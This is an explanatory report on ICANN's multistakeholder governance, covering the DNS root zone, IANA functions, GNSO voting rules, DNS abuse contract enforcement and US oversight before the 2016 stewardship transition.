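# ICANN's multistakeholder model and the 2016 IANA stewardship transition

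## What ICANN controls and how it is organised

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a California nonprofit corporation that coordinates the top level of the internet's names and numbers. It dates from 1998, when the United States government wanted to move that work into private hands. ICANN did its central technical work under a contract with the US Commerce Department until 1 October 2016, when the government let the contract expire. No government has taken on that role since. Companies, engineers, internet users and governments all help make ICANN's rules, though governments mostly advise.

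Supporters cite ICANN as a rare example of global rule-making without a treaty. Critics say the industry it regulates has too much influence over the rules. This debate now matters for artificial intelligence too, because some proposals for overseeing the most capable AI systems borrow from ICANN's design. Judging these arguments requires knowing what ICANN controls, including the short list at the centre of its role.

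### Looking up a name

The domain name system (DNS), which engineers standardised in 1987, translates the names people prefer into the numeric addresses computers use to find each other. When someone types www.example.com into a browser, the device sends a query to a resolver, a computer (often the internet provider's) that looks up addresses for other devices. APNIC's *The DNS root server system gets surprisingly few queries* (2025) describes what happens next, summarising a talk that Jeff Osborn gave to government delegates at an ICANN meeting. Osborn is president of ISC, which runs one of the root servers.

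A resolver with an empty cache queries a root server, which returns the location of the servers for .com. It then queries a .com server, which returns the location of the servers for example.com. One of those servers returns the address of www.example.com, so the browser can connect milliseconds after the first query.

Resolvers seldom go through all of it, because they store earlier answers. By Osborn's figures, more than 90% of answers come entirely from the resolver's memory, about 5% need one query to the domain's own server, and about 2% need a query to the top-level domain's server as well. Only one query in 5,000 to 10,000 reaches the root. (With some 500 trillion lookups a day, that still leaves the root with 50 to 100 billion.)

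Osborn concluded that the root servers are not gatekeepers, and he is right about the servers, whose operators copy a list and answer from it. Resolvers seldom consult that list, but this has little bearing on its importance. Every stored answer about where to find .com came originally from the root, and resolvers keep these answers for two days at most, according to the root server operators' *FAQ*. A change to the list therefore reaches nearly everyone within days.

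The root zone is a single list of about 1,450 entries, one for each top-level domain (TLD), the last part of a domain name. Some TLDs are country codes, such as .br or .fr, and others are generic, such as .com. The root zone contains nothing about the roughly 350 million names under them. An organisation called a registry runs each TLD and keeps the records of its names, which registrars sell to the public.

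Several organisations handle each change to the root zone. A registry sends new server addresses to the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), the old name for a set of record-keeping functions that ICANN now performs through an affiliate. IANA staff authenticate the request. Verisign, which also runs .com, is the Root Zone Maintainer. It signs the new version cryptographically and distributes it. Twelve independent operators then serve identical copies from more than 1,900 machines around the world. The operators have committed to serving IANA's version complete and unmodified, and they warn in their FAQ that they may decline or ignore requests to block a country or a top-level domain.

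### Why there is one list, and why it confers power

The Internet Architecture Board, a committee of senior internet engineers, set out the engineering case for a single root in its *IAB Technical Comment on the Unique DNS Root* (2000). DNS software is designed on the assumption that every domain has one maintainer. If two authorities published different records for the same name, a user's computer could not detect the conflict and would accept whichever answer it received first, so two people could click the same link and arrive at different websites. The memo also considers dividing a domain by rule, with one authority assigning names that have an odd number of characters and another assigning names that have an even number. This works only if both authorities agree on the rule beforehand, which means they still share a single set of rules.

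The board called this a technical requirement and not a policy choice, which is a little too strong. Several small alternative roots were running in those years and the internet kept working, so more than one root can exist. Harm would arise if large numbers of people relied on different roots, because names would no longer mean the same thing everywhere. The memo also acknowledges that each resolver's operator in effect chooses which servers to treat as the root. The protocol does not require anyone to use ICANN's list. That list is the root because nearly everybody treats it as the root, and because anyone who stopped using it while others continued would be cut off from names that others can reach.

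The engineering reasons for having one list with one maintainer don't determine who the maintainer should be, and governments have argued about that for most of ICANN's history.

Control of the root zone is disputed because an entry in it decides who runs a top-level domain. If IANA replaced the server addresses listed for .fr with those of a different organisation, resolvers everywhere would send queries about .fr names to that organisation once their stored answers had expired. It could then keep the existing records, change them or drop them. Deleting the entry would put every .fr website and mailbox out of ordinary reach, and neither change would require access to a computer in France.

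The day-to-day work is much more routine. IANA's *Root Operations Audit Report* (2026) lists about eighty requests for July 2026, nearly all of them housekeeping. Russia's .ru gained a name server on 14 July, Syria's .sy lost one on 23 July, and Australia's .au added a record that helps resolvers verify that answers are genuine. Many requests were withdrawn, often with a near-identical one completed soon after. Two politically heavier cases were still awaiting a decision: a transfer of Azerbaijan's .az to a body called the Information Communication Technologies Agency, pending since April, and a delegation of the Arabic-script domain for Libya. In these cases IANA has to establish who the proper operator is, not just check that an address is correct.

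### Names, numbers and protocol parameters

The root zone is the best-known part of IANA's work, but IANA has three functions, and ICANN's authority differs a good deal between them. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) performs all three, according to IANA's *Governance* page. ICANN set up PTI as a nonprofit in 2016 and is its only member. PTI keeps the records and applies policies written by separate communities.

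Policy for names comes from inside ICANN. The Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO) writes it for generic TLDs, and the Country Code Names Supporting Organization (ccNSO) handles the much narrower set of global questions about country codes. PTI does the naming work under a contract with ICANN that sets service levels, and a Customer Standing Committee monitors its performance. The ICANN Board approved changes to that committee's rules on 3 May 2026, and the Address Supporting Organization (ASO) backed them in July, according to the CADE Project's *ASO supports ICANN bylaw changes on IANA naming function reviews*. Changes to this part of the bylaws need the consent of both the Board and ICANN's participants.

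IANA keeps only the top-level pool of internet numbers, which are internet (IP) addresses and the identifiers of the networks that make up the internet. It hands large blocks to five regional internet registries (RIRs), each of which distributes addresses in its own part of the world under policies its own community makes. The RIRs hold ICANN to a service level agreement.

Protocol parameters are the code numbers that let software from different makers work together, such as the port number that marks a connection as web traffic. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body of engineers that writes internet standards, decides which registries should exist and how entries get into them. ICANN maintains the registries under a memorandum of understanding with the IETF, supplemented by yearly service commitments.

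ICANN is therefore close to a contractor for numbers and protocol parameters, keeping records for communities that govern themselves. Names are the only area where it also hosts policy-making, and most disputes over ICANN concern them.

### The corporation

ICANN is a public-benefit corporation under California law, based in Los Angeles, with a little over 400 employees. Kurtis Lindqvist, its president and chief executive since December 2024, leads the staff. Two kinds of volunteer bodies work alongside them. Supporting organizations each develop policy for one kind of identifier, and advisory committees advise the Board, which must consider their advice but can reject it.

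The Board of Directors holds the corporate powers. ICANN (2026) stated in December that the Board has 20 members, of whom 16 vote and four are liaisons who attend and speak without a vote. ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) specify who fills the voting seats, and its *Board of Directors* page names the body that selected each sitting member. The table combines these two sources.

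| Body | Who takes part | What it does | Board seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO) | Registries, registrars, businesses, trademark owners, internet providers, noncommercial users | Writes policy for generic TLDs | 2 voting |
| Country Code Names Supporting Organization (ccNSO) | Managers of country-code TLDs | Develops global policy on country codes | 2 voting |
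| Address Supporting Organization (ASO) | The five regional internet registries | Develops global policy on addresses | 2 voting |
| At-Large Community, with its Advisory Committee (ALAC) | Individual internet users | Advises on users' interests | 1 voting |
| Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) | Governments | Advises on public policy | 1 liaison |
| Security and Stability Advisory Committee | Security specialists | Advises on security | 1 liaison |
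| Root Server System Advisory Committee | Mainly root server operators | Advises on the root servers | 1 liaison |
| Internet Engineering Task Force (outside ICANN) | Engineers | Sets protocol standards | 1 liaison |
| Nominating Committee | Delegates of all the bodies above | Chooses directors | 8 voting |

The chief executive automatically holds the sixteenth voting seat. The nominating bodies propose directors, and the Empowered Community formally appoints them. The Empowered Community is a legal device through which five of these groups can act together against the Board.

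The Nominating Committee fills half the board's voting seats, so its make-up matters. It has 18 voting delegates. The GNSO's member groups send seven: one from the registries, one from the registrars, two from business users, one from internet providers, one from intellectual property owners and one from noncommercial users. ALAC sends five. The ccNSO, the ASO, the GAC, the two technical advisory committees and the IETF send one each. Registries and registrars, which operate under contracts with ICANN, therefore choose two of the 18 delegates, and commercial groups as a whole choose six. That is a modest share, but a count of seats doesn't show who has the time and money to attend the meetings.

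Several other rules in ICANN's bylaws limit who can control the Board. Officials of governments or treaty organisations may not be directors if their main work is to make or influence public policy. Each of five world regions must have at least one director and no more than five, not counting the chief executive. Directors must act for ICANN as a whole, not as delegates of whoever nominated them. They may serve up to three consecutive three-year terms. Tripti Sinha, whom the Nominating Committee chose, joined the Board in 2018 and is in her fifth consecutive one-year term as chair.

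### The mission and its limits

Article 1 of the bylaws limits ICANN to its mission of ensuring the stable and secure operation of the internet's unique identifiers. ICANN may coordinate policy on domain names only where a uniform approach is reasonably necessary for the openness, interoperability, resilience, security or stability of the DNS, and only where that policy is developed through a bottom-up, consensus-based process. Article 2 bars ICANN from competing with the registries and registrars that its policies affect.

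Section 1.1(c) of ICANN's bylaws, the clause people cite most, forbids ICANN to impose rules on services that use domain names and addresses, or on the content those services carry, beyond what its mission expressly covers. ICANN can set rules for registering a name or for settling two companies' rival claims to it, but it may not take a newspaper's website offline because of an article. Under the same clause, ICANN holds no regulatory authority from any government.

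The bar has deliberate exceptions. ICANN may take into account that domain names are also words with meanings. Nobody may challenge the registry and registrar contracts that were in force on 1 October 2016, or their renewals, on the ground that their terms exceed ICANN's mission. ICANN may also negotiate and enforce "public interest commitments", which are promises about conduct that a registry makes in its contract, so long as they serve the mission. A company might therefore promise to follow a rule that ICANN could not impose on everyone, though how far ICANN can rely on such promises is open to argument.

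People on opposite sides of the debate use the term "multistakeholder" governance differently. In this report, it means that companies, technical experts, civil society, users and governments all take part in making the rules, without a treaty.

ICANN's bylaws commit it to processes led by the private sector, which they define to include business, civil society, the technical community, academia and end users. "Private" here means non-governmental, though critics often take "private-led" to mean "run by business". Governments keep responsibility for public policy, and ICANN must duly take their advice into account. Whether business leads the rest of the private sector in practice has to be judged from ICANN's record rather than from the definition.

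"Capture" means control of a rule-making body by a group whose interests differ from those the body exists to serve. Registries, a government, or a circle of staff and long-serving insiders could capture ICANN. The bylaws list "avoiding capture" among ICANN's core values, next to a reasonable balance between stakeholders. A core value has less force than a prohibition because, under the same article, core values may conflict and ICANN will sometimes have to weigh one against another.

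### New top-level domains

ICANN has used its power over the root zone most visibly to add top-level domains, cautiously at first. *Infrastructure top level domain*, a wiki article, lists seven additions from an application round in 2000, including .info, .biz and .museum, and a similar number from a round that opened in 2003, including .asia, .jobs and .xxx.

In June 2011 the Board voted to drop most restrictions on what a generic TLD could be. Any organisation could apply for almost any string of letters, including in non-Latin scripts, for a fee of $185,000. The application round opened in January 2012 and drew 1,930 applications. The first new domains entered the root in October 2013, and most of today's roughly 1,450 TLDs came from that round.

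The next application round came fourteen years later. ICANN (2026) announced in November that it had received more than 1,600 applications by the time the window closed on 12 August 2026, from global brands, places and communities among others. That is somewhat fewer than in 2012. The root zone would roughly double if all of them succeeded, but some will not, because rival applicants often want the same word and others drop out or fail the evaluation.

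ICANN opened a forum for public comment on the applications on 17 November 2026 and will keep it open until 16 March 2027. Anyone who wants to stop an application must instead file an objection with an outside dispute resolution provider on one of a few legal grounds: the proposed name might confuse users, for instance as the plural of an existing one; infringe legal rights; unfairly target a distinct group of people; or offend generally accepted legal norms of morality and public order. The bylaws permit the last ground, despite the bar on regulating content, because they make an allowance for names as words. The objection concerns the word after the dot, whatever the websites under it publish. A successful applicant signs a registry agreement with ICANN, which binds it by contract to ICANN's rules.

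## How registries and registrars are bound by contract and help write the rules

ICANN regulates by private contract. The operator of a generic top-level domain must sign a registry agreement, and a company that wants accreditation to sell names in those domains must sign a registrar accreditation agreement. ICANN's heaviest sanction is to end the contract. Most country-code registries have never signed anything comparable, so ICANN's policies for generic domains don't bind .de or .br.

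A registry agreement lasts ten years and normally renews unless the registry has committed serious breaches. It sets technical standards and requires the registry to deposit copies of its records with an outside custodian. An accreditation agreement lasts five years and requires a registrar to collect and check its customers' contact details and deal with reports of abuse.

Changing a contract normally takes the consent of both sides, but registries and registrars agree in their ICANN contracts to obey "consensus policies" developed by the GNSO, including future ones. Once ICANN adopts such a policy, it binds every company it covers without a new signature. EuroDNS's *ICANN 85 Mumbai*, a registrar's account of a 2026 meeting, describes the other way to create duties, in which ICANN negotiates amendments directly with the registries and registrars.

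### The picket fence

The contracts limit the subjects a consensus policy may cover, because few companies would promise to obey any future rule on any subject. People at ICANN call this limit the "picket fence". Annexes G-1 (for registrars) and G-2 (for registries) of ICANN's bylaws list the permitted subjects, all of which the bylaws treat as part of ICANN's mission. These subjects include security and stability, disputes over who may register a name, and the accuracy of registration data.

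The contracts also bar consensus policies from setting what a registry charges, changing the fees it pays to ICANN, or altering the terms on which its agreement renews or ends. These limits protect the companies' income as well as keeping ICANN out of matters that don't concern it.

Whether a problem falls within the scope of consensus policy can depend on how precisely it is defined. Criminals often buy domain names in large batches, and in 2022 and 2023 a small team of GNSO Council members considered whether a policy could restrict bulk registration. *DNS Abuse Mitigation*, a GAC briefing that governments used in June 2026, says ICANN's compliance staff told the team that they didn't track bulk buying because the contracts placed no limits on it. Nobody could settle what "bulk" meant either. The team concluded in May 2023 that the topic did not belong to consensus policy "at the moment".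 By December 2025 the Council had approved a policy process on a narrower version of the problem, the access that new customers get to automated registration tools.

### How a proposal becomes a rule

A proposal now under discussion, on "associated domain checks", shows the procedure. Someone planning a phishing campaign may register dozens of names, so that losing one hardly matters. The GNSO's *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report* (2026) explains that a registrar that finds one malicious name has no contractual duty to examine the same customer's other names. An attacker may therefore lose them one at a time, as victims report them. ICANN research found associated domains for 56.4% of the malicious registrations it examined, according to CircleID's *ICANN Study Links 56% of Malicious Domains to Related Registrations*. The researchers used public data. Registrars can also see account records, so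 they may be able to find more.

The formal procedure starts with an issue report, in which ICANN's staff describe the problem and check that it lies within ICANN's mission. The GNSO Council, the elected body that manages policy work on generic domains, requested one on 14 August 2025. Staff published a draft in September, took public comments, and finished the report in December. On 11 December the Council voted to start work on associated domain checks and to delay work on automated registration tools until the work on domain checks had progressed.

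The next step was a charter, which sets out the questions a working group must answer. Noncommercial members objected to parts of the draft, so the Council had a small team revise it and adopted the result on 15 January 2026. The working group first met in Mumbai in March. Governments sent four delegates, including an FBI agent and an officer of the Greek police. The group published its initial report on 18 August 2026, ahead of its February 2027 target.

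Under the draft, a registrar with actionable evidence that a customer is using a domain name for phishing or similar abuse must look for associated names and investigate them. These might be names in the same account, on the same servers, or with a common pattern. The duty doesn't apply when criminals have hijacked a customer's domain. It also doesn't cover names held at other registrars, so abusers could avoid it by spreading their names across accounts at several registrars.

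The draft gives registrars much discretion. An investigation must be "practical and proportionate", and the policy must not require registrars to obtain data that isn't reasonably accessible to them. The draft doesn't prescribe how they should weigh what they find. This discretion makes sense because two customers of the same reseller may have nothing else in common, but it will make it harder for ICANN to prove that an investigation was poor.

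The public had 40 days to comment, until 28 September. CircleID's *ICANN Commenters Urge Limits on Proposed Domain Abuse Checks* reports broad support for the checks and requests for safeguards so that weak associations don't lead to action against legitimate domains. CADE's *ICANN opens public comment on DNS abuse mitigation proposals* said the group would start reviewing those comments at ICANN's October meeting in Bali.

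The group then writes a final report, which the Council must approve before the Board can act. The Board must give at least 21 days' notice before it adopts a policy that substantially affects third parties, and must afterwards publish its reasons and each director's vote. The Board can't substitute its own version. If the Council approved the policy by a supermajority, the Board can reject it only by a vote of more than two-thirds, or at least 11 of its 16 voting directors. ICANN's staff then work with a team of volunteers to turn the recommendations into detailed requirements, and set a date from which every registrar must comply.

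### Who can block a policy, and who can pass one

The Council votes in two houses. The bylaws (ICANN, 2018) give three seats to registries, three to registrars, six to the Commercial Stakeholder Group (businesses, trademark owners and internet providers) and six to the Non-Commercial Stakeholder Group. ICANN's Nominating Committee appoints three more members. One votes in each house, and the third has no vote.

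The Contracted Parties House, where the registries and registrars sit, has seven votes, and the Non-Contracted Parties House has thirteen. The May 2026 bylaw changes, which the CADE Project reported, do not affect these seats. The table shows how many votes each threshold requires.

| Council decision | Rule in the bylaws | Votes needed (contracted house and other house) |
|---|---|---|
| Request an issue report | More than a quarter of each house, or a majority of one | 2 and 4, or 4 or 7 in one house |
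| Start a policy process within ICANN's remit | More than a third of each house, or more than two-thirds of one | 3 and 5, or 5 or 9 in one house |
| Approve a policy by ordinary majority | A majority of each house, with support from at least three of the four stakeholder groups | 4 and 7 |
| Approve a policy by supermajority | Two-thirds of each house, or three-quarters of one and a majority of the other | 5 and 9, 6 and 7, or 4 and 10 |

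Approving a policy always requires at least four votes from the contracted house. Registries and registrars hold six of its seven votes, so together they can block any policy that would bind them. Four of their votes are enough, since only three would remain in favour. An absence has the same effect as a vote against, because under the draft voting procedures of the GNSO (2010), the number of votes required depends on the seats in each house, however many members attend.

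Neither the registries nor the registrars can block a proposal alone. If all three registry members vote against one, the registrars and the Nominating Committee's appointee can still supply the four votes it needs.

The contracted parties can't pass a policy alone, because they need at least seven votes in the other house and hold no seats there. They can open a policy process alone with five votes in their own house, and the other house can do so with nine.

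CircleID's *ICANN is Broken*, an essay critical of ICANN's recent record, says these rules give contracted parties "a de facto veto" when they act together. The arithmetic supports this, but the business and noncommercial members in the other house also have a veto, which they can use to stop registries and registrars from loosening a policy that already binds them.

The contracted house's veto is more useful than the non-contracted house's, because the existing contracts stay in force when a proposal fails. That suits a company that wants no new duties but doesn't help a bank whose customers are losing money to phishing. The non-contracted house also has more trouble acting together, since trademark owners generally want more information about who holds a name and privacy advocates want less. According to CENTR's *ICANN85 abuse policy discussions expected to move at light speed*, the Commercial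 Stakeholder Group and the governments asked in Mumbai for a faster timetable on associated domain checks. The registrars resisted, and so did the noncommercial group, which wanted a reasonable period for public comment.

The bylaws justify registries' and registrars' role in making policy by committing ICANN to let "those entities most affected" help develop it. This is sensible because the companies know what their systems can do and will have to carry out the rules. But people who lose their savings to a phishing site are also affected, and the advisory committee that represents ordinary users has no vote on the Council.

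### Negotiating the contract directly

ICANN chose to negotiate its main recent rules on DNS abuse. According to ICANN's *Contractual Compliance gTLD Registry Audit Report* (2026), its contracts define DNS abuse narrowly as malware, phishing, botnets (networks of hijacked computers), pharming (sending users to a false site without their knowledge), and spam that delivers any of these. A shop that takes money for goods it never sends isn't committing DNS abuse unless it also does one of these things.

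Governments had been calling for action on DNS abuse since at least 2020. ICANN and representatives of the contracted parties negotiated new terms, which ICANN published for comment on 29 May 2023. The terms require a registry or registrar with actionable evidence of DNS abuse to take prompt and appropriate steps to stop or disrupt it.

The GAC broadly supported the text but asked ICANN to consider changes on several points, including the definition of abuse and the consequences of non-compliance. Other commenters thought the duties too weak. ICANN left the proposed text unchanged and put it to a vote of registries and registrars. Voting opened that October; 80% of registries' votes were in favour, and registrar approval reached 94%. The Board approved the amendments on 21 January 2024, and they took effect on 5 April, a little over ten months after publication.

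Negotiation was therefore fairly quick, and the picket fence doesn't restrict negotiated terms in the same way, because the companies consent to them specifically. The disadvantage is that users, security researchers and governments can comment on the draft but have no vote. In 2021, an independent review of ICANN's security work recommended that abuse and security experts join the team negotiating such contracts. The Board rejected the recommendation in July of that year, and the GAC accepted that it had procedural grounds for doing so.

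The companies must also consent, and they may not want to do so again. According to EuroDNS's account, whose author co-chairs the registrars' group on abuse, contracted parties were reluctant to negotiate again so soon. They looked instead for gaps that a consensus policy could fill, and ICANN's staff chose associated domain checks from among them. Companies that would have to carry out the checks therefore helped choose the subject, in addition to having votes on the result. This is some evidence that contracted parties influence the agenda, though it also shows that they don't oppose every new duty.

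### Enforcement, and whether it has reduced abuse

ICANN's compliance department enforces both consensus policies and negotiated terms. It usually begins in private, and if that fails, it publishes a notice of breach with a deadline to fix the problem. A company that misses the deadline can lose its contract. ICANN's *Notice of Termination of Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2026) to the registrar DOMUS went out two days after such a deadline and took effect 16 days later.

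ICANN first terminated a contract for DNS abuse in August 2026, more than two years after the amendments took effect. The contract was with Trustname, an Estonian registrar that advertised itself as "bulletproof". Names registered through Trustname impersonated banks and a government tax agency. The company took no action for weeks, and acted only after ICANN intervened. The fullest account is *What TrustName's Termination Tells Us About DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026), by NetBeacon, an anti-abuse institute that the .org registry created.

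ICANN's *Notice of Breach of Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2026), dated 10 June, was the first of four sent to the registrar Trustname. It cited the company's failure to act promptly against abusive domain names and gave it until 1 July to comply. ICANN sent a second notice on 26 June and a third on 16 July. By then Trustname had described the measures it was taking, but ICANN found that its handling of abuse reports still fell short. According to CircleID's *ICANN Terminates Two Registrars as DNS Abuse and Compliance Failures Escalate*, ICANN sent the fourth notice on 26 August and terminated the agreement the next day, effective 11 September.

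ICANN had two separate grounds for acting against Trustname. The registrar had missed a deadline to cure a breach, and it had committed four breaches within twelve months, one more than the three required.

Termination stops a registrar from selling names in any generic TLD, but it doesn't cancel the names already sold. ICANN transfers those names in bulk to another registrar, at no extra cost to their holders. This protects innocent customers from losing a website through their registrar's misconduct. Abusive customers may be transferred too, and the new registrar then takes on the duty to act on their abuse.

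NetBeacon concludes that the amendments "have teeth", and they do give ICANN the power to punish a persistent offender. But Trustname kept its accreditation for 93 days after the first notice, and a phishing campaign can do its damage in far less time. Most enforcement therefore has to prompt registrars to act before ICANN threatens their contracts.

There is some sign that it does. ICANN opened 192 investigations in the first six months, leading to the suspension of more than 2,700 names, according to its *New Report* (2024). NiceNIC's *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement* puts the two-year totals at nearly 530 investigations, more than 480 of them resolved, and more than 25,000 abusive names dealt with. After the first six months, new investigations fell to an average of about 110 per half-year, which could reflect better behaviour by registrars or less active enforcement.

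In June 2025, ICANN's compliance staff told the GNSO Council that all their enforcement under the amendments relied on requirements that hadn't existed before (*Responses to the GNSO Council DNS Abuse Small Team*, 2025). EuroDNS also says registrars who used to ignore reports have become more engaged, which is useful testimony, though it comes from the industry.

Between July 2025 and June 2026, the department closed about 14,000 complaints about registrars' handling of abuse, rejecting 97% as invalid and sending about 475 on to a registrar (ICANN, 2026). It closed an unusually high 6,045 in May 2026, but the rejection rate is still about 95% without that month. A complaint about real phishing can be ruled invalid because staff check whether the complaint concerns something the contract covers and don't judge whether the domain was being used for abuse.

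None of these figures shows whether there is less phishing. The Board told the GAC in 2024 that compliance statistics couldn't measure the amendments' overall impact, because staff see only the cases that reach them. CircleID's *ICANN's New Data Sharpens the Picture of DNS-abuse Enforcement* similarly cautions against treating a rise in complaints in newer data as proof of more abuse, or a larger caseload as proof of tougher enforcement. The amendments have changed what ICANN can punish and apparently how some registrars behave, but their effect on the amount of abuse remains unproven.

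ICANN is trying to rely less on complaints. In January 2026 it published an audit of the registries for 21 generic TLDs, some of which had high abuse scores. The audit covered the new duties. In April ICANN's compliance staff presented the *Proactive DNS Abuse Mitigation Enforcement Framework* (2026), a plan for finding breaches that complaints and audits miss.

### Who pays for ICANN

ICANN gets well over nine-tenths of its ordinary income from the registries and registrars it polices, through fixed fees and a small charge for each year that a name is registered. It takes in more than $150 million a year, according to CircleID's critical essay. Country-code managers also contribute, as do the five regional internet registries, which together pay less than $1 million a year. Application fees for new TLDs are separate because they cover the cost of the application round.

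Losing one small registrar costs ICANN little, because the names move to a competitor that pays the same charge on them. But ICANN depends on the industry as a whole, since it earns more when people, including criminals, register more names. This gives it a financial reason to be wary of rules that would make registration slower or more expensive. That incentive doesn't prove that money has decided any particular policy, and Trustname's termination shows that ICANN will act against a company that pays it.

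### How long policy takes

ICANN's first major policy, the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute Resolution Policy, was also its fastest. It lets a trademark owner recover, without going to court, a domain name that someone else registered in bad faith. According to CircleID, work began in May 1999, the Board approved the policy in October, and an arbitration panel gave the first decision in January 2000.

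| Rule | Work began | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute resolution policy | May 1999 | First decision, January 2000 | About 9 months |
| First new generic TLDs | May 1999 | Board chose seven, November 2000 | 18 months |
| Privacy and proxy services | October 2013 | Unfinished in 2025 | More than 11 years |
| Registration data policy | May 2018 | In force, August 2025 | Just over 7 years |
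| DNS abuse amendments | Draft published May 2023 | In force, April 2024 | A little over 10 months |
| Associated domain checks | Issue report requested August 2025 | Initial report, August 2026 | 12 months so far |

The comparison makes 1999 look somewhat better than it should. ICANN could start from a detailed proposal for the dispute policy that the World Intellectual Property Organization had already published, and it had far fewer established interests to satisfy. The ten months counted for the amendments also exclude the negotiations that produced the draft.

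Privacy and proxy services replace a customer's details in the public record with their own. Under the policy, ICANN would accredit these services. CircleID's essay blames the delay on contracted parties that don't want the cost. They may well have been in no hurry, but their veto can't fully explain the delay, because the Council and the Board both approved the recommendations in 2016. The work stalled afterwards, while staff and volunteers were writing the detailed requirements and European privacy law was changing what registrars could publish.

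That law also prompted a new policy on registration data. In May 2018 the Board used its emergency power to impose a temporary policy, which can last no more than a year, and the GNSO began work on a permanent one. The GNSO finished its main recommendations in 2019, but the resulting policy didn't take full effect until August 2025.

The Standardized System for Access and Disclosure would give police, trademark owners and others a common way to request details that registrars no longer publish. A GNSO working group recommended it in 2020. A team was still revising the proposal at ICANN's June 2026 meeting, including how to verify who is asking, according to eco's *ICANN86 Readout* (2026).

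Policy work on associated domain checks has moved fast by these standards. In ICANN's *DNS Abuse Mitigation PDP 1 Update* (2026), the working group's leaders described the four months from the request for an issue report to the launch of the policy process as "lightning sped". But the process could fairly be dated from October 2022, when a Council team recommended narrowly focused policy work on malicious registrations. The Council didn't begin any for another three years.

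Governments want the checks in force before the first domains of the new application round enter the root. They repeated this after the Bali meeting in October 2026, though not as formal consensus advice, according to Domain Brief's *Die Regierungen wollen strengere Regeln gegen Missbrauch, bevor neue Endungen online gehen*. They also want registrars to finish checking a customer's contact details before a new name starts working. Registrars now have 15 days, which is longer than many malicious names remain in use. The registrars have agreed to keep discussing the deadline, and the GAC proposed continuing until ICANN's Lisbon meeting in March 2027. Nobody has yet decided whether any change would come through a consensus policy or another negotiation.

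## How the United States government supervised ICANN until 2016

Jon Postel began keeping the internet's lists of names and numbers as a graduate student in Los Angeles, when the network was still ARPANET, a US Defense Department research project. He continued after moving to the University of Southern California, under contracts with the department's research agency. People came to call this work IANA, although IANA was not a legal entity. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that later supervised ICANN, wrote in *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998) that IANA "describes a function more than an entity".

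By the mid-1990s the lists were worth money. Network Solutions, a private company, had a monopoly on registering names in .com, .org and .net under a 1992 agreement with the National Science Foundation. Trademark owners were fighting people who had registered their brands as domain names. In 1996 Postel proposed up to 150 new top-level domains. Later that year IANA and the Internet Society set up a committee, which settled on seven. Neither plan won enough support, partly because businesses thought engineers dominated the process. Postel and his colleagues knew how to run a registry, but nobody had given them the authority to regulate the market by deciding who could sell domain names.

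### The White Paper and the founding of ICANN

In July 1997 President Clinton told the Commerce Department to privatise the management of domain names. NTIA published a draft plan in January 1998, received more than 650 comments, and issued its final policy, known as the White Paper, in June. In it, NTIA invited the private sector to form a nonprofit corporation, based in the United States with directors from around the world, to take over the work. The new body was to keep the system stable, encourage competition, make policy from the bottom up and represent the internet's users. NTIA also wanted safeguards against capture "by a self-interested faction".

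In the draft, NTIA had proposed to add up to five new domains itself and to set the criteria for registries and registrars, but it left those decisions to the new corporation after commenters objected. The White Paper had no legal force.

NTIA did not want national governments or intergovernmental organisations to manage names and addresses, and it offered them only a non-voting advisory role. The United States planned to end its own oversight once the corporation was stable, by 30 September 2000 at the latest.

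Postel chose ICANN's first directors. Milton Mueller, a Georgia Tech professor who took part in these debates and later wrote a history of them, said Postel did so "somewhat secretly, somewhat arbitrarily" (Hendrix, 2025, *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future*). Postel died in October 1998, and the government signed its first agreement with ICANN on 25 November.

### Four agreements

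Congress never gave the government statutory authority over the domain name system, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance* (2016) points out. The government's power over ICANN came from agreements it had signed with ICANN and one other company.

The first was the memorandum of understanding of November 1998. The Commerce Department wanted proof that a private body could do the job before handing anything over, so the two sides agreed to "design, develop, and test" the new arrangements together (ICANN, 1998). The department kept general oversight in the meantime. Neither side paid the other, and either could leave on 120 days' notice. NTIA's *Amendment 1*, an early change, barred ICANN from altering or replacing the registry agreement for .com, .net and .org without the department's approval.

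The memorandum was due to end in September 2000 but lasted until 2006, when a Joint Project Agreement replaced it. That agreement ended on 30 September 2009, when ICANN and the Commerce Department signed the Affirmation of Commitments. Under the Affirmation, both accepted evaluation by review panels, and either could withdraw at any time. ICANN no longer had to satisfy the department that it was ready for independence.

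The Affirmation did not change the IANA functions contract, which authorised ICANN to perform all three IANA functions. ICANN had held this contract since 2000, according to the Coordination Center for TLD RU (2012), which runs Russia's .ru domain. The contract had an expiry date, so NTIA periodically had to decide whether to award it to ICANN again.

The U.S. government's fourth agreement was with Verisign. In October 1998, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Amendment No. 11* (1998) authorised Network Solutions to keep running the primary root server while ICANN took shape. Verisign later acquired the company and took over editing the root zone file. ICANN could therefore recommend changes to the root zone but couldn't make them. The agreement has also limited what Verisign may charge for .com names.

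### A root zone change before 2016

NTIA published little about its part in the process until December 2014, when NTIA (2014) released a set of slides using an imaginary domain, .ntia. Suppose its registry wanted to replace one of its name servers. The change went through these steps:

1. The registry sent the request to ICANN, whose IANA staff reviewed it and ran technical checks.
2. ICANN sent NTIA an automated, cryptographically signed email. It listed the server to remove and the server to add, certified that ICANN had followed its procedures, and asked for authorisation.
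3. NTIA checked that the message had arrived securely and was complete, and that it included the certification.
4. NTIA authorised Verisign to make the change, by secure email or through a web system introduced in 2010.
5. Verisign ran its own technical checks, edited the file, and told NTIA and ICANN which version of the root zone would contain the change. ICANN then informed the registry.

To create a domain or move one to a new operator, ICANN first had to send NTIA a report on the case, and the ordinary process could begin only after NTIA acknowledged it. In November 2014 NTIA received 47 requests to change the root zone file, 30 to update the separate database of contact details, and 22 to create or transfer domains, and it answered all of them within 24 hours.

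NTIA called this role "clerical and administrative" and said it made no judgement about the content of a request. Its head, Strickling, told the Senate much the same in 2015 (*Testimony of Assistant Secretary Strickling*). The record supports them on routine work. According to the Congressional Research Service, NTIA never refused a change that ICANN sent it, although it had the power to.

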